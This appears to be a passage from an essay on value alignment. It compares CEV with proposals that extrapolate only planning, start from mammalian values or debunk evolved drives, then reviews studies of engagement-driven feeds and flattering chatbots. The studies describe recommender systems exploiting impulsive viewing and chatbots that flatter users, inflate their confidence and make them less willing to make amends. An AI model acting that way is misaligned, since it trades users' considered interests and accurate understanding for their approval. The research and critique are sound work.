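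Nobody can run that comparison yet, but researchers can test parts of it. Some people seem to care unusually little about approval, including, according to Byrnes, sociopaths. If he is right about where ideals come from, such people should disown fewer of their desires, and the ones they do disown should mostly interfere with something else they want. Researchers could measure sensitivity to approval before asking about disowned desires, so that nobody could adjust the theory to fit the answers.

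Universities that assign roommates at random offer another test, because the students have not chosen roommates who already share their ideals. Researchers could ask new students which of their desires they would like to lose, and ask again after each of the next two years, with a different roommate each year. If students' answers changed to match each roommate's, it would be hard to say which year's version of a student an AI should extrapolate. If students who began with very different answers moved towards the same ones whoever they lived with, that choice would matter much less, at least for the desires they came to agree on.

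## Which part of human motivation an AI should extrapolate

Both Freds reflect with their whole minds, including the drives they are judging. An AI could instead extrapolate only the part of a person that plans, start from the motives all people inherited, or give a motive less weight because evolution produced it. These choices can lead to different results even for someone with an ordinary problem.

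Suppose Ruth craves something sweet most evenings. Her father had diabetes, she is afraid of getting it too, and she usually regrets the cake by the next morning.

| What the AI starts from | How it treats the craving | What it would do for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A model of her whole mind | Lets an improved Ruth decide how much it counts | Whatever the improved Ruth would want for her |
| The part of her mind that plans | Ignores it, unless it enters her plans | Help her avoid the cake |
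| The motives that humans evolved | Counts it as a human value until it does serious harm | Leave small indulgences alone and step in as the danger grows |
| Her values, minus those that evolution explains away | Gives it little weight | Hard to say, because evolution also explains her fear |

### The whole mind as its own judge

CEV takes in a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as the extrapolation needs. Yudkowsky wants this because a short list of principles would leave out most human drives, as his sum of components from U₁ to U₂₄₅ illustrates. A smaller sum shows how much damage a few omissions can do. Suppose that Ruth's evenings depend on her health (U₁), the pleasure of eating (U₂), sharing dessert with her husband (U₃) and running her own life (U₄), and that the AI has three options:

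| | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | U₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the cupboard | +3 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Do nothing | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bake smaller cakes when she asks | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +3 |

An AI with only a perfect copy of U₁ would lock the cupboard, which is the worst of the three options for Ruth. Adding U₂ would only produce a tie between locking the cupboard and baking smaller cakes, and the AI could break it only if the programmers had also thought of U₃ or U₄. Yudkowsky's larger example of the same mistake is an AI that protects people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

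Yudkowsky expects real proposals to do worse than this, because their supporters usually want to give an AI moral statements without the emotions behind them. "Protect people's health" is a sensible instruction for someone who already knows that people would resent being locked out of their own kitchens. He thinks these supporters imagine teaching such statements to an attentive human student, and then expect a machine to react the same way.

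This part of his argument is now dated. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside for their owners, and specifying all the common sense this takes seemed difficult. A language model can already predict which of the two somebody will miss, and its user can just tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Such a system would probably not lock Ruth's cupboard if someone told it to protect her health. But Yudkowsky's argument still applies to what an AI pursues, because an AI could correctly infer that Ruth wants to run her own life and give that no weight.

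Yudkowsky says that even a passing whim has some weight under CEV, so Ruth's wish for cake tonight counts, although the predictable horror of a future self can override it. If Ruth understood her own risk, she would probably still like cake but might wish she thought about it less.

The AI need not manage Ruth's desserts. Yudkowsky would rather it changed a few background rules of the world than arranged the details of people's lives. His example of an existing rule is that people age, sicken and slowly lose neurons, which he calls the opposite of what he would prefer. The rule that too much sugar damages the body seems like another candidate. If the AI could change it, Ruth could eat cake every night without fear, though she would still have to decide whether she wanted to be someone who craves it.

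Another problem with modelling whole minds is that a sufficiently detailed model of Ruth might itself be conscious. The narrower proposals might reduce this risk. Yudkowsky considers requiring that the models not be conscious, but he worries that this could bias the results. Any such bias would likely affect cravings, because a model that felt nothing might underestimate how much Ruth's craving bothers her or how much she enjoys giving in to it.

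### Only the part that plans

People's choices are often inconsistent, so no single utility function (a consistent scoring of outcomes) fits them all. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that published Yudkowsky's essay, suggested an explanation that might make extrapolation easier. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (Muehlhauser, 2012) draws on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to describe a theory in which at least three brain systems assign values to a person's options.

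- The Pavlovian system makes animals approach things like food and withdraw from things like pain. In one experiment, food moved away from animals that approached it and became easier to reach if they retreated, but they could not help approaching. This system draws Ruth towards the smell of cake.
- The model-free system, which many researchers identify with habit, stores how well an action has turned out before. Suppose that an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then someone poisons the cheese. This system goes on favouring the lever, because it stored the value of pressing without storing what pressing leads to. It has Ruth opening the cupboard at nine o'clock on the day her doctor warns her about sugar.
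- The model-based system plans. It learns what leads to what, and compares possible courses of action. It would give up the lever as soon as it learned about the poison, and it has Ruth thinking about her next blood test.

Planning every action would take far too much computation, so animals also rely on the two cheaper systems.

This could make a consistent planner look inconsistent. Suppose Ruth's planning system scores fruit at 5 and cake at 2, while her other two systems together score fruit at 1 and cake at 6. Planning has 80% of the influence on what she does in the morning, but only 30% by evening, when she is tired.

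- Morning: fruit 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, cake 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8
- Evening: fruit 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, cake 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8

No fixed scores for fruit and cake can explain why a woman chooses fruit in the morning and cake at night. An AI that read only the scores from her brain's planning system would find that she prefers fruit at both times. Muehlhauser tentatively thought that on reflection he might accept the planning system's preferences as his values, and reject the other systems' preferences as approximations to them that take less computation. Nobody knew how the brain combined the three systems, or whether the planning system had anything like a coherent utility function.

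The first version of his post described Yudkowsky as welcoming the idea like an unexpected gift. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he had said something quite different. The idea sounded suspiciously convenient to him, and he expected someone to announce that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

Huck Finn's story illustrates this worry. Huck reasons that he should report Jim, but a reluctance he can't defend in argument stops him. If that reluctance came from one of the systems that use less computation than planning, an AI that extrapolated only his planning would lose the best thing about him. Muehlhauser could reply that most people's planning takes friendship into account, since they think about their friends and make sacrifices for them. That is true of people who have noticed what their friends mean to them, but Huck had not, and under this proposal the AI would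 ignore everything outside his deliberation.

Other commenters doubted that the planning system deserves special trust. One pointed out that natural selection acted only on what the systems produced together. A planning system that produces too much worry about the distant future may do no harm in a person with healthy appetites, but make that person miserable if the appetites are removed. Another suspected that people get much of their fun from things they do without planning, so a world built to their plans might be dull. Someone replied that people could redesign their minds to enjoy whatever they had planned. That may be possible, but it would be a much larger change than helping Ruth to eat less cake.

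Planning also serves cravings. In Dayan's account, the planning system's values depend on the person's current motivation, so a hungry planner values food more. Ruth may work out on Saturday morning which bakery is still open and drive across town to it. Frankfurt's willing addict can plan his next dose carefully. If planning can serve cravings in this way, the division between planning and habit is different from the division between endorsed and disowned desires. Muehlhauser's proposal would help Ruth with the nine o'clock habit, but it might also help her plan the trip to the bakery.

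We also don't know whether the systems are separate enough for an AI to extract one. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues agree that habits and goal-directed actions depend on cleanly separable brain circuits. But they argue that researchers have been too quick to equate habits with model-free learning and goal-directed actions with model-based learning. On an older view, which goes back to William James, a habit is a familiar action triggered by a familiar situation, with no estimate of the action's value. If that is right, Ruth's nine o'clock trip to the cupboard doesn't reveal a preference that an AI could reject.

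Berridge's salt-deprived rats raise a further difficulty. They suddenly jumped on a lever they had learned to avoid, and neither a stored value nor a fixed reflex would have changed overnight. Their reaction seems to have taken account of what their bodies now needed, which, in the theory, belongs to the planning system. The systems may also train one another. If Ruth feels guilty after each slice because of what she knows about diabetes, she may slowly stop reaching for the cupboard, and her deliberation will then have shaped her habit.

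The poisoned cheese still suggests a useful test, even if the brain has no clean boundary. An AI could ask whether Ruth would take the same action if she had just learned that its result had changed. If she would open the cupboard even knowing it was empty, the AI can learn very little about what she wants from seeing her open it.

### Starting from what mammals share

An AI could also learn what Ruth values by watching her. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour and revises its guess as it sees more. The system needs some initial idea of what people might value, and it can do harm while that idea is wrong. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't know what the pet means to the family.

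Sarma and Hay propose to get the initial idea of human values from biology. They divide what people call human values into three parts: mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For mammalian values, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mostly on old regions deep in the brain. Sarma and Hay hope that this makes the core of human values much simpler than human societies would suggest.

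A better starting point would let the AI learn from fewer examples, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose it considers two explanations of Ruth's evenings. If she prefers cake to her health, she should eat it on 90% of evenings, and if she prefers her health but often gives in to an urge, she should eat it on 60%. Over ten evenings she eats it on seven. This evidence multiplies the odds of the first explanation by

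(0.9 ÷ 0.6)⁷ × (0.1 ÷ 0.4)³ ≈ 0.27

An AI that started out thinking the two explanations equally likely is now 79% confident that Ruth has been giving in to an urge. One that started with odds of nine to one that she prefers cake is still 71% confident that she does. It would need another ten evenings like these to change its mind, and it might buy her cake in the meantime.

Sarma and Hay also expect a capable AI to find that many conflicts are shallower than they look. They borrow an example from negotiation theory, in which one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second really wants noodles, Thai food will suit them both. A sweet but harmless dessert might similarly resolve the conflict between Ruth's craving and her fear. Some desires can't be reconciled this way. When two people each want to outrank the other, the AI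 may find no deeper motive that could be satisfied differently.

Of the three parts, Ruth's craving is closest to the mammalian core, since the seeking system drives animals to look for food. Her fear draws on a mammalian system too, but that system evolved for threats like predators. To fear a disease that may be twenty years away, she also needs human cognition, some medical knowledge and the memory of her father's illness. Sarma and Hay use the core as a first guess, to be refined by observation, and they say explicitly that mammalian values are not the same as human values. They do not suggest that an AI should treat the core as more authentic than the rest, which would mean favouring Ruth's craving for cake over her fear.

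They are less clear about what should happen to the third part. They describe desirable AI behaviour as mammalian values merged with AI cognition, and accept that values which people owe to historical accident may or may not reappear. Some of these would be no loss, such as the habits that kept a family alive in a war zone it has since escaped. But the core contains rage as well as care, and Sarma and Hay note that rage can bring feelings of triumph when it leads to victory. Much of what restrains rage, such as courts and the idea that strangers have rights, belongs to the third part, and an AI that rebuilt human values from the core might not rebuild those restraints.

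The research programme has since become more cautious. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) call the three parts "simply one possible framing" and warn of major controversies in the underlying fields. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) gives another version, with a separate part for the products of human deliberation, including millennia of culture. This version at least makes it harder to overlook the restraints on rage.

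### When an adaptation no longer fits

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum essay, goes further and defines human values as the evolved adaptations that concern which outcomes people prefer. Some of these serve a person and their relatives, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that let people live in groups, such as accepting that most of this money belongs to someone else. The essay presents this definition as an alternative to CEV, arguing that CEV's extrapolation is too loosely specified to rely on. It acknowledges that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its hypotheses are no more than plausible stories. It claims only that the field gives an AI a clear target for research.

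The target is vaguer than a utility function because, according to the essay, people's evolved moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. Nearly everyone's intuitions rank human survival above extinction, but they don't determine how to trade individual freedom against group cohesion. Many utility functions are consistent with all the rankings these intuitions provide, and an aligned AI could use any of them. In Ruth's case, her evolved values presumably rank a long life with some cake above an early death, but don't determine how much cake is too much.

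Evolutionary psychologists use the word "mismatch" for adaptations that suited our ancestors' surroundings but don't suit ours. According to the essay, an AI would ask what it should do about them. In the essay's example, people love sugar and fat and then get diabetes and heart attacks. The AI could respect the appetite and let people eat themselves to death, act on the values people would have if they had evolved for their present surroundings, or look for a compromise. It could also improve the drugs that reduce appetite.

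The essay concedes that evolutionary theory doesn't answer this question, so it looks at what societies do. When little is at stake, societies let people do as they like. As the stakes rise, they nag, print warning labels and shame people. The essay says most people want this because they don't want to die. An AI that followed this pattern would say nothing about one slice of cake, warn Ruth if her blood sugar rose, and press her harder if it kept rising. Ruth may well want the warnings, but it is less obvious that she wants anyone to shame her.

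For serious mismatches, the essay concludes that the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they met the conditions of Yudkowsky's CEV, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. A commenter observed that this looks continuous with CEV, and the essay's author largely agreed.

The added condition is a doubtful improvement. Type 2 diabetes usually appears in middle age or later, after most people have had their children, so selection might do little to weaken Ruth's sweet tooth, even over many thousands of years of modern diets. It might do more to change her wish for children, because now that people can have sex without reproducing, selection favours those who want large families for their own sake. A more evolved Ruth might crave cake as much as ever and want six children, and the present Ruth would have no reason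 to take her advice on either subject. Only the older conditions, about knowledge and better thinking, are useful here.

Other commenters objected to the starting point. One argued that copying evolved human values into an AI would not make it safe, because those values include a will to power, which covers ambition, hierarchy and dominance. The essay's proposal partly addresses this, since the AI would care about people's well-being and have no such drives of its own. But an AI without ambition could still help ambitious people dominate others.

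The same commenter thought that deriving values from evolutionary psychology would push an AI towards tribalism, since concern for all humanity is "a late and strange development". The author replied that tribalism made sense on the savannah but is maladaptive in a world with eight billion people and nuclear weapons, and that "tribe" should now mean roughly the whole species and its pets. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribes are destroying one another now.

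The essay replies that tribalism is like a sweet tooth, an adaptation that now harms the people who have it. This works for a nuclear war that would kill everyone, but less well for conflicts that one side can win. A group that seizes its neighbours' land may benefit from it, and a dictator's taste for dominance may serve him and his children as well as it would have served a chief on the savannah. Objecting to these motives requires concern for the victims, whether or not the motives harm the people who have them. The essay could draw this concern from the evolved compromises that allow people to live together, but those compromises originally covered the members of a group. The mismatch rule supports extending them to everyone only where failing to do so would harm the group too.

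### Holding a drive's origin against it

If evolution explains why Ruth wants sugar, perhaps the AI should give her craving less weight. Philosophers have developed a family of arguments of this kind, mostly about moral beliefs, under the name of evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad introduce them with a story about a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. The debunking argument gives evolution the role of the pill:

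1. Natural selection did much to shape a certain value, such as loyalty to one's own group.
2. Natural selection does not track the truth about what is valuable.
3. So the value is unjustified.

The first premise is an empirical claim that is hard to test for many particular values. Sharon Street, who developed a well-known version of the argument, supports the second premise by saying there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors have descendants. The conclusion also needs the unstated assumption that nothing else supports the value. For example, someone who took the pill and later looked up baobabs in a botany book can believe what the book says.

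This argument applies poorly to a craving, which contains no claim that could be justified or unjustified. Ruth can want the cake while believing that she would be better off without it. The argument applies much better to her belief that an early death would be bad for her, which evolution explains at least as easily as her sweet tooth. An AI that discounted her values because of their origin might therefore dismiss her reason for refusing the cake and leave her with the craving.

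The argument would be more useful if it removed aggression and spared compassion, as some versions seem to do. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoism but not universal benevolence. In their view, selection favoured people who looked after themselves and their relatives, so it cannot easily explain concern for distant strangers, and careful reasoning may explain it better. Dale and Saad also cite Isaac Wiegman's attempt to debunk the values behind retribution. If both arguments worked, Fred would keep his grounds for kindness but not for revenge.

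Most compassion, however, begins with children, relatives and friends and does not extend to everyone. Panksepp and Biven's list includes both care and rage among the systems that mammals inherited. The first premise is as true of a mother's love as of Fred's hatred. Huck's loyalty to Jim is loyalty to a friend, so the argument would threaten it too. Universal benevolence might survive the argument, but if people reach it by extending the care they already feel for those close to them, it is awkward to debunk that care and still keep the benevolence that grew out of it.

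Some hostile feelings might also escape the argument. A person may be furious about an injustice to strangers in a distant country, and that anger is as hard to explain by selection as benevolence towards the same strangers. The argument separates partial motives from impartial ones, and both compassion and anger can be of either kind.

Dale and Saad see a similar danger in training an AI to respond to these arguments. François Jaquet, for example, argues that people favour their own species because of tribal tendencies, and that this undermines the preference. An AI that learned to accept his argument might also discard everything else that comes from tribal tendencies, possibly including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

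Broader versions of the argument apply to every value. If they succeeded, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values are correct, and the AI would have nothing to do for Ruth or anyone else. Street avoids this result by holding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as facts about etiquette do. Nobody thinks table manners are mistaken just because a different history would have produced different ones.

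Origins can still matter on such a view. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, and suppose that ideal reflection, with full information about how the belief evolved, would eliminate it. Evidence about the belief's evolution would then be evidence against it. If Ruth sometimes finishes a cake to avoid wasting it, an improved Ruth might stop. Debunking could enter CEV in the same way. Its programmers need not discount any drive because of its origin, since "knew more" already includes knowing where one's drives came from, and the person can decide what follows. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a reason to expect that this knowledge will often change very little.

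Dale and Saad do not recommend discounting evolved values. They call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, and would rather have an AI respond to them too little than too much, because a wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree.

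One proposed test would use three copies of a language model, one a utilitarian, one a believer in strict moral duties and one a defender of common sense. The testers would give the copies fabricated evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against the killing would block it. This is a good test for any AI that will hear clever arguments about human drives. It would be even better if some trials used sound arguments, because copies that never changed their position would also pass the test as proposed.

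### No common wish to find

All these proposals look for something that people share beneath their disagreements, either an inherited core or wishes that would agree once extrapolated. Leibo and colleagues doubt that it exists. They reject the idea that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden, objective and that people disagree because they misunderstand what they really want. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay when they mention the difficulty of finding an objective "that everyone's better self would endorse". They think societies contain conflicts that no amount of argument would remove, and hold together because they have ways of settling them. They also suspect that attempts to align an AI with everybody may end with one group imposing its values on the others.

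They would have AI systems aim for appropriateness instead, meaning a community's sense of what to do and say. People maintain this sense largely by showing approval and disapproval. It varies with the setting and over time, and much of it is arbitrary. An AI guided by it would not need to know what an ideal Ruth wants. If it were taking orders in a restaurant, it would bring her the cake. If she had asked for help with a diet, it would remind her of the diet. If it were organising her birthday, it would probably get a cake even if she were on a diet.

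That is close to what a sensible person would do, and it avoids most of the difficulties about true selves. But it only partly succeeds as an objection to CEV. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single theory of morality for everyone to discover. He also says that if humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must fail visibly and safely. CEV leaves the AI to investigate whether a common wish exists. Leibo and colleagues give good reasons to expect that it would find little agreement, perhaps not much more than that nobody should starve or be turned into paperclips.

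Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good, and here extrapolation has an advantage. In Huck's town, the appropriate thing to do with a runaway slave was to report him, and an AI that had learned the town's norms would have known to do so. The doubts that Byrnes's Approval Reward raises about ideals also apply to norms that people maintain by approval and disapproval. Someone has to be able to ask whether people would want a norm if they understood how it affected others. That question requires extrapolation, even if the answers never add up to a common volition.

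A person can live with conflicting desires much as a society can get along without agreeing. Ruth may have no hidden preference about cake that further thought would reveal, only a craving and a fear that will both still be there next year. She can live with both, for example by having dessert on Saturdays and keeping none in the house. An AI that tried to work out what Ruth really wants might discard this arrangement as a compromise between two confused impulses. If it instead asked her how she manages now, it could help her keep to the arrangement, and ask again if she grew tired of it.

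## What people respond to and what they endorse: evidence from current AI systems

Most current AI systems learn what people want partly from how people respond. A recommender system, which chooses the next post or video on a website, learns from clicks and time spent. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people rate more highly. If Ruth had such a system in her kitchen, it would count each slice of cake she ate as evidence that she wanted more. So many people now use these systems that researchers can measure how far people's responses differ from what they say they want. The results give limited, imperfect evidence about the gap between urges and endorsed desires.

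### One more video

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party to explain how a company that sincerely wanted to make its users happy could still make them worse off. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

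In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective system. The impulsive system reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the site at all, taking into account the time the impulsive system is likely to waste.

Suppose Ruth watches short videos in bed. The model needs four numbers:

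- v is what a video is worth to her reflective system while she still wants to watch. Let it be 2.
- W is what she would get from spending the same time asleep. Let it be 1.
- q is the probability, after each video, that her reflective system wants another. Let it be 0.9.
- p is the probability that a video appeals to her impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If she visits the site, the average number of videos she watches is

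1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the average net value to her is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos she wants to watch, ten on average. The second part covers the videos she watches after she has had enough. Each of these reduces her sleep and gives her no benefit.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
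| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.8, Ruth watches 14 videos instead of 10, and the value she receives falls from 10 to 6. The company sees only that her visits are longer. If it had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to about 0.93, by finding videos that held her considered interest for longer, she would also have watched about 14 videos, but their net value to her would have been about 14. If the company keeps raising p, her visits get longer until they are no longer worth it to her, and then she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a site heavily and then announce that they are deleting their accounts.

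Some moreishness can be good for Ruth, because more gripping videos may also be better ones. Suppose that each video is worth 2 + 0.4p to her reflective system. At p = 0.5 she watches 11 videos with a net value of 11, which is better than the 10 she would get with no impulsive viewing. At p = 0.8 the net value falls to 9.2. If Ruth could choose p on reflection, she would therefore keep some moreishness, just as she might want a smaller appetite for sweets without wanting to lose it.

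The model rests on the assumption that Ruth really wants what her reflective system prefers. This carries the same risk as Muehlhauser's idea of extrapolating only the part of the brain that plans. In the model, the late videos are worth nothing to her by definition. A real Ruth might have laughed at them and been glad of it, and someone would have to ask her to find out.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

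Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would repost them, reply to them, linger over them and so on. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the tweet's author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If it was political, they also said how it affected their view of each political side.

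The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
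| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked angrier political tweets, and users liked these less than the political tweets in a plain list of recent tweets. Across all tweets, though, they liked the algorithm's picks very slightly more. This suggests that engagement is some guide to what people want, but a poor one when anger holds their attention.

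Milli and colleagues then tested a remedy. They re-sorted the roughly twenty tweets shown to each person by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new list had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that drop came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's list.

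This is a problem for the view that people will disown their hostility as soon as they stop to think. These participants mostly objected to hostility aimed at themselves. An AI that treated their answers as what they endorse would protect them from insults but keep supplying insults to the other side, as Fred's cousin would want.

The participants may have been more open-minded than this suggests. They could choose from only twenty or so tweets, about half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in a person's ratings by favouring tweets that were less hostile to out-groups. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side. The change seems sensible, but the preference for less hostility came from the researchers. Yudkowsky would want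 to know whether the users would have asked for it under extrapolation.

The participants also tended to be younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. They judged individual tweets in one sitting, so the study did not test whether they would prefer the re-sorted list after using it for a month.

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the same company's feed with people's general values. It measured 19 values, such as caring and tradition, in 715 American users recruited in autumn 2024 and in the posts available to them. People followed accounts whose posts roughly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and those the algorithm promoted from these accounts was −0.15. In a replication, this second correlation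 was still negative for Democrats but very slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may be part of the explanation. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a vegetarian who argues with a post that mocks vegetarians might see more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their data on participants' own likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people.

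The vegetarian may be proud of arguing back, rather than giving in to an urge she disowns. The system's mistake is to treat her reply as a request for more of the same. Some of the gap between what people respond to and what they endorse may therefore come from systems misreading behaviour that people stand by, and that part of the gap is not evidence of which drives they would give up.

### Flattering chatbots

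Chatbots test the wish for approval more directly, because they can supply approval on demand. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them without good reason.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

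*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain created several versions of one chatbot by giving it different instructions. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. About 400 participants each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. But they rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

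This result may not show a preference for comfort over truth, because the participants had little chance to see the benefit of accuracy. The policy questions had no agreed answers, and the emails ended up about equally good whichever version of the assistant people used. Participants may just have disliked an assistant instructed to point out problems in their reasoning. They also did not want as much flattery as possible, since they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

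Flattery seems to do more damage when people are judging their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they had been right than those given a non-flattering one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated its answers as 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Effects on people's judgement were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented quarrels.

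The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may help explain the result. If so, its users approved of advice that left out something they needed to know. Their approval is poor evidence of what they would want if they knew more, for much the same reason that people who took revenge were poor judges of whether it had helped.

Not every experiment finds that flattery distorts what people do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants faced a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before choosing. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it moved choices away from initial leanings. The choices of people who had leaned opposite ways ended up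 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82.3% expected the opposite. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on decisions that had a correct answer.

This seems to be because the flattering advice still contained useful information. A more flattering version moved people less, but even with it, they went no further towards their initial leanings than they did without a chatbot. Participants found this version less useful and enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

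Two differences between the studies help reconcile these findings with those of Cheng and colleagues. Cheng's team compared a flattering chatbot with one that did not flatter, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann also compared it with no chatbot. The participants' decisions also differed, in that few people's opinion of themselves depends on how they divide an imaginary portfolio, but it may well depend on whether they were to blame for a quarrel with their sister.

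Information helps only if the chatbot provides it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Of the people who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the rate among people who worked with an ordinary chatbot. The paper attributes this to the chatbot offering examples that fit the user's guess, which makes the user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Someone in this position feels well informed, so asking whether they endorse their belief would not reveal the problem.

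Flattery may also have slower effects. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked regularly to a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people, felt about as understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. If the effect is real, an extrapolation should add it to what people know before asking whether they want to be flattered.

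### Reliance that a person would endorse

Developers know that approval can mislead, and some now ask their chatbots to consider what a user would endorse. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, accepts a person's reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, tells them to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. This direct rule addresses some of the same problems, and a chatbot can follow it without guessing what anyone would think on reflection.

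The endorsement test is more flexible than such a rule but harder to apply. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot every evening whether she may have dessert. She may enjoy the conversation and be content to let the chatbot decide, or she may be losing confidence in her own judgement and hate the thought of that. Her messages could be the same in both cases. The chatbot could ask her, but if she has come to want its approval, she may give whatever answer she thinks it would like.

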